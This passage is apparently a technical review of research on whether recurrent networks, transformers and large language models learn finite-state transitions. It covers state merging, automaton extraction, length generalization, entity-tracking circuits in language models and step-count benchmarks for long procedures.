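The training objective doesn't reward a network for having fewer states. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by how gradient descent, the usual training method, affects two nearby vectors. Suppose two strings should lead to the same answers and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the second string's vector towards the first string's improves the answers for the second string, because nearby vectors give similar outputs.

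To turn this into a prediction, they modelled two vectors that training can move freely, together with smooth functions that turn each vector into outputs. In this model, the squared distance between the vectors at the end of training is

$$\lVert dh \rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2}$$

$A_{\text{low}}$ measures how much the correct outputs for the two strings differ, over all the continuations in the training data. $A_{\text{high}}$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of data and with how strongly the outputs respond to that distance. If $A_{\text{low}}$ is zero and $A_{\text{high}}$ is negative, the two terms on the right cancel and the vectors end up in the same place. For a network with small initial weights, this becomes roughly

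$$y^*_{1,i} = y^*_{2,i} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad C < N\,G^{\,n-m}$$

Here $y^*_{1,i}$ and $y^*_{2,i}$ are the correct outputs when continuation $i$ follows each string, and $N$ is the number of continuations. $G$, which is below 1, is the factor by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training. $m$ is the length of the shorter string, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the network. In words, two states merge if they never need different answers, there is enough data, the initial weights are small enough, and the strings are long enough.

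The effect of length can be large. If the training data contains all strings of up to 10 digits, two strings of length 2 share 511 continuations, counting the empty one, and two strings of length 8 share only 7. But if $G$ were 0.1, the right-hand side would be about 51,000 for the short pair and 700 million for the long one. Longer strings should therefore merge first, and short strings may never merge. The experiment showed such a length threshold, which also explains why the final table had redundant states.

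All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged in the experiment agreed on every possible future output. This is expected for parity, because two strings with different future outputs also have different current outputs, and a network that fits its training data can't give them the same vector. The length threshold is better evidence for the model, as are the effects the researchers found when they varied the data and initial weights.

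Every network in that test fitted its training data. Those with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept the complete tree and scored 50% on strings of length 100, the same as guessing. With more data and smaller initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100%, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp. An extracted table shows which side of the boundary a network is on. The same check would be worth running on recurrent networks with high sharing factors.

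The simple model leaves out much of what happens in training, including that all the vectors depend on shared weights. It can't predict where the boundary will lie, because $C$ is unknown. It also doesn't produce the tree stage, so the researchers needed a second version in which vectors for strings of different lengths learn at different speeds and move apart before they merge. They found similar results on random tasks with one to seven states and with a different type of hidden unit.

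### When the learned machine must match the true one

Van Rossem and Saxe also argue that if the finished table is finite and fits the training data, it must match the true machine as long as the data include every string up to a length equal to the true machine's number of states. The parity machine has two states, so the data would need to include every string of one or two digits.

This condition is too weak as stated. A machine could track parity for two digits and then output "even" for every longer string. It would have redundant states and fit all strings of up to two digits, but fail at length 3. By a standard result in automata theory, two machines with $a$ and $b$ states that agree on every string of length up to $a + b - 2$ agree on all strings. Parity needs two states, so a learned machine with 10 states or fewer that fits all strings of up to 10 digits must compute parity. If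 the machine has more states, the tester can minimise its table and compare it with the true one, which requires no assumption about the training data.

### Recurrent networks that meet unfamiliar states

If a table isn't closed, a long input can take the network into hidden states it never reached in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that this is why many recurrent language models fail on long texts. According to their "unexplored states hypothesis", a model trained for long enough on short texts overfits to the states that occur near the beginning of a text, soon after the hidden state starts at zero.

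Mamba-2, a state-space language model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, showed signs of this. In its smallest version, the spread of the hidden state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. Comparing predictions with and without the early part of a long text showed that the largest version's predictions depended heavily on the earliest tokens, although these should hardly matter thousands of tokens later.

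If unfamiliar states are the problem, training the model from more realistic starting states should fix it without using longer texts. The researchers trained three sizes of Mamba-2 for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state.

| Starting state during the extra training | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
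| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| Final state from a different text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Works to 32,000 tokens | Works to 32,000 | Works to 32,000 |

Results improved as the starting states more closely resembled those that long texts produce. Starting from an unrelated text's state worked about as well as continuing the same text, which suggests that training on those states mattered more than training on long texts. The researchers extended models from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with 500 training steps.

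"Works" here means the model predicts the next token at least as well late in the text as it did within the trained length. A model could do this using only recent tokens, so the researchers also tried tasks that require a long memory. A 780-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 tokens with the matched noise could find a five-digit number anywhere in 256,000 tokens. Copying was harder. Small models trained on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right at length 300, and 47% when their training included states from other sequences. None of these tasks requires computing an exact state after a long series of updates, so the experiments don't show that the same fix would work for parity or $S_5$.

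By contrast, once the parity network's table had closed, longer inputs could not lead to new states. The state it reached after 10,000 digits was one it had already visited within the first ten. Longer training had helped close the table, and Merrill and Tsilivis likewise found that training past perfect accuracy compressed a network's states and made its table easier to extract. But in Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's language models, longer training on short texts made the failure on long ones worse.

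Results on simple tasks also show that recurrence does not guarantee generalization to longer inputs. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, trained networks on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. A plain recurrent network scored 100% on parity but between 61% and 99% on six tasks in which the first few symbols determine the answer and the rest are distractions. An LSTM scored 100% on five of those six tasks but only 60% on another task, tracking a position on a ring, where the plain network scored 100%.

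Pert and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, scored 53.4% on parity, barely above chance. They trained it on final answers and averaged three runs. The same design tracked parity up to length 1,000 for Chung and colleagues, but they trained it to give the state after every input and reported the best of many runs.

Pert and colleagues' own network combines neighbouring parts of the sequence in pairs, using one shared operation, so it performs an associative scan by design. It can also encounter combinations that were rare in training. On a task with brackets nested up to six deep, it scored 98.5% after training on strings of up to 40 symbols, which rarely contained some of the combinations that long strings require. It scored 100% after training on strings of up to 60. For this kind of network, the extracted table would list the result of combining each pair of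 blocks. Pert and colleagues suggest extracting this table as future work.

### Learning the table by asking questions

Listing states in advance works for small networks but can fail for larger ones, where it is hard to know how finely to divide the hidden vectors. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) introduced an active method based on L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying how particular strings should be classified and then submitting a complete automaton to be checked.

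The network can classify individual strings, but it can't establish whether a proposed machine matches it on every string. The extraction method therefore compares the proposed machine with a second one, built by dividing the network's hidden vectors into very coarse regions. When the two machines disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. If the proposed machine is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse and one of them has to be split. The final machine contains only states that some real input required.

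The process stops when the two machines agree, but they can agree without either matching the network. The counterexamples it finds are more conclusive. For example, one LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net".

### Why transformers are harder

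A transformer has no single vector carried from one input to the next, so the tester must choose some activations to treat as states. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) chose the activations just before the output layer and applied an extended version of the L\* method. They trained one-layer transformers on strings of length 32 and tested them at length 100.

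On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and their accuracy over the last ten positions was 46%, no better than guessing. But in two of three runs, the method extracted the exact two-state parity machine, because it searched only short strings and stopped when it found no disagreement between the machine and the transformer. The machine correctly described the transformer's behavior on those strings but not on longer ones.

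The same extraction from a recurrent network would reveal more about how the network works, because its own update carries out the transitions. In a transformer, later positions never read the activations just before the output layer, so those activations can't be the state from which the next one is computed. Adriaensen and Maene similarly describe a transformer as mapping the whole string to a state, with no recurrent connections to carry out individual transitions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) call the transitions they extract more of a "simulation" than a true picture of how the transformer works.

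Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96. The number of distinct hidden vectors showed no clear pattern, but the number of distinct attention patterns rose and then fell, somewhat like the number of states in their recurrent networks. The count depended heavily on the tolerance for treating two states as the same. A much larger tolerance gave a single state, and a much smaller one gave as many states as there were inputs.

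### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) tests how well transitions can be recovered from a transformer when the true ones are known. The training sequences come from hidden Markov models, systems that move at random between hidden states and emit a visible symbol from each. These hidden Markov models all have four states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities, but they differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state.

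X trained small two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, sorted their activations into four clusters, and matched each cluster to a true state using known labels. It then counted how often one cluster followed another on new sequences to get a table of transition probabilities. The scores below measure this table's distance from the true one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so lower is better.

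| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

In the first row, an untrained transformer with random weights gave almost as good a table as the trained one, because most of the state could be inferred from the symbols alone and the clusters reflected this. Without this comparison, the trained network's result would have looked like a success. Training made a clear difference only in the middle row, and when the symbols revealed little about the state, the method recovered nothing. Any attempt to extract states from a transformer should include an untrained network as a control, since it takes little compute.

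X also swapped activations between sequences. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, swapping in activations from a different state changed the prediction far more than swapping in activations from the same state, with a gap of 0.227 on the same kind of scale. The gap was 0.072 in the moderate case and 0.002 in the hardest. Replacing an activation with the average for a chosen state also moved the prediction towards what that state should emit, except in the hardest case, where the average for the wrong state worked about as well.

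These swaps show that the clusters affect the prediction at the same position, but they don't test whether the transformer uses one state to compute the next. If, as the paper's label for them suggests, the activations came from the end of the second, final layer, changing them could not have affected any later position. A transformer that worked out the likely state afresh at every position would also produce clusters that follow one another with the right probabilities, because the sequences do. Recovering the table from such a model would be evidence that it represents the states, but not that it contains a transition operator. To find one, a tester would have to change a state in an earlier layer and check whether the predictions at later positions follow the transition rule from the changed state.

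## Applying the tests to language models

Most of the models discussed so far learned one artificial task from data that the researchers controlled. Someone testing a finished language model can't calculate its sharing factor and rarely knows how long its training inputs were, so "longer than in training" has no clear meaning. Probing and patching still work if the weights are available, but their results depend on whether the model answers at once, writes out its steps, or does extra computation in hidden vectors.

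### Following objects through boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories about seven boxes to study models that answer immediately. Each story lists the contents of the boxes, then describes some objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models were Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

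If a model updated a state after every operation, its vector at the final "the" should contain the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. The researchers trained a probe for each of 100 objects to read its location from that vector. In CodeLlama, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the story, where chance is about 12%. Probes that only had to tell whether an object was in the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model had worked out the contents of the queried box but had no usable record of what was in the others.

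The probes found no evidence that the model worked through the operations on that box one by one, layer by layer, after reading the question. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, and the probes found no such order. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel at the last token.

The permutation models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned did combine updates from layer to layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own result differs because their stories name the objects outright. This seems right, and it also undercuts their description of the task as "fundamentally sequential". The last operation that names an object determines its location, so a model can find that operation without updating anything, much as the gridworld network finds the last contact with a wall. The result is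 little evidence of what the same models would do with updates that they have to compose.

### The suppression tag and its failures

Putting an object in a box uses much the same mechanism as the opening description, although many of the attention heads differ. To study removal, the researchers compared the scores a model gave to objects with and without a sentence removing one of them. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the story, but the removed object's score rose much less, so it fell behind the others. This happened even when the question was about a different box.

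Probes found a "removed" signal at two words in the sentence, the object's name and the box number. To see which signal the model used, Tang and colleagues erased them one at a time. Erasing the signal at the object's name made the model include the object in its answer again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore tags the object as gone from the whole story rather than from a particular box.

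In the original stories, every object appears in only one box, so the tag gives the right answer. Testing on longer stories of the same kind would therefore not reveal that the models rely on it. The researchers wrote three new kinds of story in which the tag should fail, with 300 stories of each kind. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object, and the share of those errors that erasing the tag corrected.

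| Story | CodeLlama-13B: failures | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object is "removed" from a box it was never in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| An object is removed, then put in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The repair rates are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever single layer worked best. The first kind of story is also a doubtful test, since a human reader told to remove a hat from the wrong box might well assume the hat is gone. The other two kinds each have only one right answer.

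The third kind is the most informative about order. Erasing the tag repaired few of CodeLlama's failures there, and Tang and colleagues point out that the model also has to work out which operation came last. Llama almost never failed on these stories, which a tag that ignores order can't explain. It must have some way of letting the later "put" outweigh the tag. (Its 50% repair rate rests on only a handful of failures.)

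A tag that works the same way for every removal is closer to the constant-depth parallel algorithms, and is neither a transition operator nor a specialised circuit. It tends to fail on a particular type of story rather than at a particular length.

### Redirecting a lookup after a swap

A swap is harder to handle with tags because the sentence describing it names boxes, not objects. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave four Gemma and Llama models stories in which, for example, box R holds a rabbit, S a sock and T a toy. R and S then swap contents, and the model has to say what R contains.

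A model could rewrite the contents of boxes R and S as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original pairs and redirect its lookup when the question arrives. In the second case, it would look up the original contents of S when asked about R and those of R when asked about S, while its lookup for T would not change.

The patching results supported the second account. Information about the sock passed straight from its first mention to the answer position, without going through an updated representation of box R. Patching the colon just before the answer also had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. Some information about the swap was present at the full stop, but it affected the answer only for the queried box.

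In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. One group of these heads acts as a pointer. Copying the group's attention pattern from a story that required looking in a different place raised the score of the object in that place by 6.79. In a control, the score of an object found only in the other story rose by 0.26. The group evidently carries the location to look in rather than the object found there. The other models had similar circuits, although the Llama models relied on different parts of the attention calculation.

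Both studies find that the models don't build a complete updated state after each operation and do most of the computation when the question arrives. But the removal tag doesn't depend on the box number, whereas the swap circuit depends on which boxes the sentence named. "In parallel" is also a poor description of the swap circuit, because it has to find the other box before it can find the object, and it passes the result from one group of heads to the next.

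A single swap is only one update, so this circuit can't show whether the model has a rule it could apply repeatedly. Oh and Demberg found the same pattern with more boxes and an added distractor swap. A chain of swaps would be a different problem, and with five boxes it would be the $S_5$ task.

A model that redirects its lookup at question time might trace the queried box backwards through such a chain of swaps, doing one lookup for each swap that involves the box it has reached. If each swap exchanges a random pair of five boxes, an average of 40% of the swaps will require a lookup. The model's accuracy should then depend on the number of these swaps and hardly at all on the total number. A tester can check this by varying one number while holding the other fixed.

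### What changes when the model writes its steps

A model that writes a chain of thought must do two things to produce each new state. It must find the next input, then look up which state follows from that input and the state it has just written. Neither task grows with the number of steps, except that the next input is harder to find in a longer input because there are more places to search.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes how language models count items in long texts. When they reason in writing, they fetch one record after another and keep a compact internal representation of the running count. If the prompt also contains the transition rule, the model has to find the right entry in the rule as well. The models tested in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) did significantly worse with many possible actions per state than with many states and few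 actions, so searching the rule may be harder than remembering the state.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the transition rule inside a 12-layer transformer built like GPT-2. They trained it on three tasks with 60 states each, including addition modulo 60 and the even permutations of five objects. Each task has 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of state and input, and 60 of these lead to each state.

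The first test was for shortcuts that use only the inputs. Each training sequence took its inputs from one part of the set, such as the permutations that cycle three objects, while the test sequences mixed the parts. The transformer got every test sequence right, but an LSTM trained on the same sequences did not.

Patching then showed that nearly the same components mattered at every step. These were the first feed-forward layer, at the position of the input needed next, and the last few feed-forward layers, at the position of the latest written state. The final feed-forward layer contributed 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

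To see how this layer worked, the researchers listed the 60 combinations that each of its neurons responded to most strongly and compared them with the 60 that lead to each state. They assigned a neuron to a state if the match scored at least 0.2, on a scale where a perfect match is 1 and a random neuron scores about 0.017. By this lenient standard, 90% of the neurons could be assigned to a state, and 15.5% matched perfectly.

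Two further measures compare the sets of neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, that are active on two prompts. Compression applies to prompts that lead to the same state, and distinction to prompts that lead to different ones:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|} \qquad\qquad \text{distinction} = 1 - \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

Both averaged close to 1 at every step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the transformer contains a finite automaton.

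That conclusion needs care because these neurons sit just before the output. Any model that reliably writes the right state needs something there that promotes it, however the model worked the state out. Written steps also merge different histories automatically, because every history that leads to a given state produces the same written token. Near-perfect compression among prompts at one step doesn't show whether the model uses the same lookup for every step and every length. The patching result is better evidence of reuse, because the important components hardly changed between steps.

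Another of Zhang and colleagues' figures could seem to count against reuse. Of the neurons active at a step, 79.7% belonged to the right state (precision), but these were only 25.3% of all the neurons assigned to that state (recall). The researchers attribute the low recall to different steps activating different neurons. But recall may be low simply because they counted so few active neurons. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so their ratio implies that the count was about a third of the number of neurons assigned to the state. Recall could hardly have exceeded 32% even if every active neuron had been correct. Comparing the active neurons for the same state and input at steps 3 and 8, for example, would show whether they differ between steps.

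### Wrong, missing and extra steps

The researchers also tested what happens when some of the written states are wrong. Errors in older states made almost no difference, but when the most recent state was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.017, about the same as guessing among 60 states.

A transition operator should behave this way, although they treat it as a weakness to repair. In these tasks, applying an input to the wrong state always gives the wrong next state. The experiment is in effect a written version of the transplants in looped transformers, and the test is whether the model outputs the state that follows from the inserted one. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that does this from one that has broken down.

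Training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. The model trained this way recovered the true state from its internal vectors at an earlier position, and it could no longer do so when the researchers blocked its access to that position in the last layer. It was more robust because it relied less on the steps it had written, so those steps are also a poorer guide to how it gets its answers.

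In another version, the training data left out some intermediate states. The model learned to compute up to three transitions at one position, and each state became readable in a later layer than the one before. When the researchers suppressed the first state, the second almost disappeared. The model was applying transitions in consecutive layers, so it must have learned the rule in more than one set of weights.

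A transformer trained on sequences of up to 20 inputs, without position codes, failed on longer ones. It got 98.3% of sequences right at length 21, 52.7% at 23, 8.8% at 25 and none at 30, while an LSTM got every sequence right at these lengths. The transformer's neurons also became much less accurate at steps beyond the longest trained length. Because these neurons respond to combinations of state and input, the drop could mean either that the update failed or that the model fetched the wrong input. Patching in the vector for the correct input would show which had failed.

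### The automaton and the low sharing factor

Ebrahimi and colleagues' κ of 0.28 for transformers with chain of thought suggests that the lengths share very little, but it can be consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues examined trained models and mostly compared steps, while κ depends on how many examples are needed to learn several lengths. A transformer that used a single update table but found the next input differently at each length would produce both results.

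Zhang and colleagues' attention maps give this some support. Some heads carried the needed input directly to the position of the latest written state. As sequences grew longer, other heads began to gather information about all the inputs at the separator before the written steps, and the model then used this combined information. At least the way the model finds the needed input seems to change with length.

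The tasks also differ. The κ of 0.28 is for addition modulo 5, and a model that has to learn 3,600 table entries might share much more. In both studies, though, transformers with chain of thought failed on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

The most likely reading is that these transformers share most of the update across lengths and little of the search, but nobody has tested this directly. Zhang and colleagues' compression measure could test it without any new training, by comparing the neurons active for the same state and input in sequences of length 12 and length 18. High compression would mean that the update is shared, which would make the search the most likely cause of the low κ.

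### Hidden steps

Some models have room for intermediate steps but don't write them down. Liang and Pan studied one such design, CODI, in which a model learns both to write its steps and to reach the same answer through a fixed number of hidden vectors, six by default. These vectors contained the intermediate states on short problems, but generally only the last one or two on longer ones. Patching also shows where the model uses these states.

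A problem with two updates has one intermediate state, which was readable at all six hidden positions. The researchers corrupted an input that this state depends on, then restored vectors from a correct run. Restoring the vector at the marker that opens the hidden steps returned accuracy to as much as 100%. Restoring the first hidden vector recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring later ones recovered nothing. So in this design too, a state can be easy to read at a position where inserting it no longer changes the answer.

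Attention carried the last input by a different route, directly to the answer position. When the researchers corrupted that input, restoring the hidden vectors had no effect. The model therefore performs the first update around the start of the hidden steps and the second at the answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate state, but it doesn't show that one rule performs both updates.

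On problems with up to 31 updates, the last input still went straight to the answer. Giving the model more hidden vectors didn't help it work through more states: the pattern was much the same with anything from 1 to 20. The task made this possible. With modulus 50, only 20 of the 49 possible inputs keep all states distinct, so the chance that none of the last three updates merges any states is

$$\left(\tfrac{20}{49}\right)^3 \approx 7\%$$

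Most problems therefore lose some information about their early inputs shortly before the end. Liang and Pan tested updates that never merge states, using prime moduli and a function-composition task. Their results on both suggest that this model's hidden vectors can't carry a long computation.

### Counting steps in current models

The most common evidence about large language models comes from a simpler test, which gives the model a complete procedure and counts how many steps it executes before making an error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word and a list of words whose numbers they had to add up, then found the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. If the error rate per step is a constant $h$, the survival formula gives $(1-h)^K = 0.8$ for a list of $K$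 words, which yields the last column.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

These are models from 2025. No comparable count seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026, which can probably manage longer lists.

Even very large models failed on lists of more than about six words when they didn't write out their steps. But addition doesn't require a running total, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Models that answered directly couldn't multiply even two matrices, while those that reasoned in writing could multiply substantially more.

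Studies from 2026 mostly use open-weight models, and their results vary widely with what a step involves. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), by contrast, most of the 16 open-weight models tested followed a chain of simple logical implications almost perfectly through 64 steps, and several were still perfect at 128.

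Some of those perfect scores came from models expected to give short, direct answers. A fixed-depth transformer can't apply 128 implications one per layer in a single pass, so if these models did answer directly, they must have used a scan or a shortcut. An unbranched chain may allow an easy shortcut, such as looking for the symbol that implies no other.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) uses a task with no known shortcut. The model, gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, a standard function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code, by calling simple tools 196 times in the right order. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model carried four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were exactly right. Another 71 runs produced no code, including some that the researchers aborted.

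In Panda and colleagues' test, where the same model had to do the arithmetic itself, it was among those whose accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. The number of steps a model can execute therefore depends on both the model and the task. It also matters whether the model has to plan. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) puts the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on permutation puzzles at a depth of 27, but solving these puzzles seems to require finding the right moves as well as carrying them out.

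### What step counts reveal about mechanism

In its successful runs, gpt-oss-120b must have carried the state through all 64 rounds of MD5, because no lucky guess produces a 128-bit code. It was repeating one procedure in its written steps. The number of correct steps doesn't show whether the same internal components handled round 3 and round 50.

Accuracy on final answers is weaker evidence, because a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written reasoning with the correct steps on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. It found that 14.5% of the correct answers followed reasoning that contained an error.

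Failures are just as ambiguous, because an accuracy curve doesn't distinguish a model that loses its place in the procedure from one that applies the update wrongly. In seven of Pai and Xian's long runs, the model lost its place and skipped from round 39 to round 48. It did this in none of the successful runs.

Earlier mistakes can also distort the measured error rate. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation history and found that models that answered directly became more likely to make new errors, even with over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected. Earlier mistakes can't explain a model's first error, so they don't affect the survival formula, which depends only on first errors. To measure how well a model applies a rule at step 100, though, a tester should give it 99 correct steps first.

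Panda and colleagues' step check gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. It counts a step as correct if the model applied the right operation to its own earlier values, even if those values were wrong. Among models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first incorrect one fell from 89% in the shortest procedures to 28% in the longest (about 27 of 95 steps). Missing answers and unfinished procedures were also common, so unreliable arithmetic was only part of the problem.

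A tester can also change a written state and let the model continue. If the tester replaces the state after step 40 with a different valid one, a model that applies the rule to what it has written should produce the state that follows from the new one, whereas a model that recomputes from the inputs should return to the original sequence, as Zhang and colleagues' transformer did after training on errors. The test requires an interface for editing the model's reasoning, but no access to the weights. Repeating it at several steps and input lengths would show where the model stops following the rule, though not which components carry it out.
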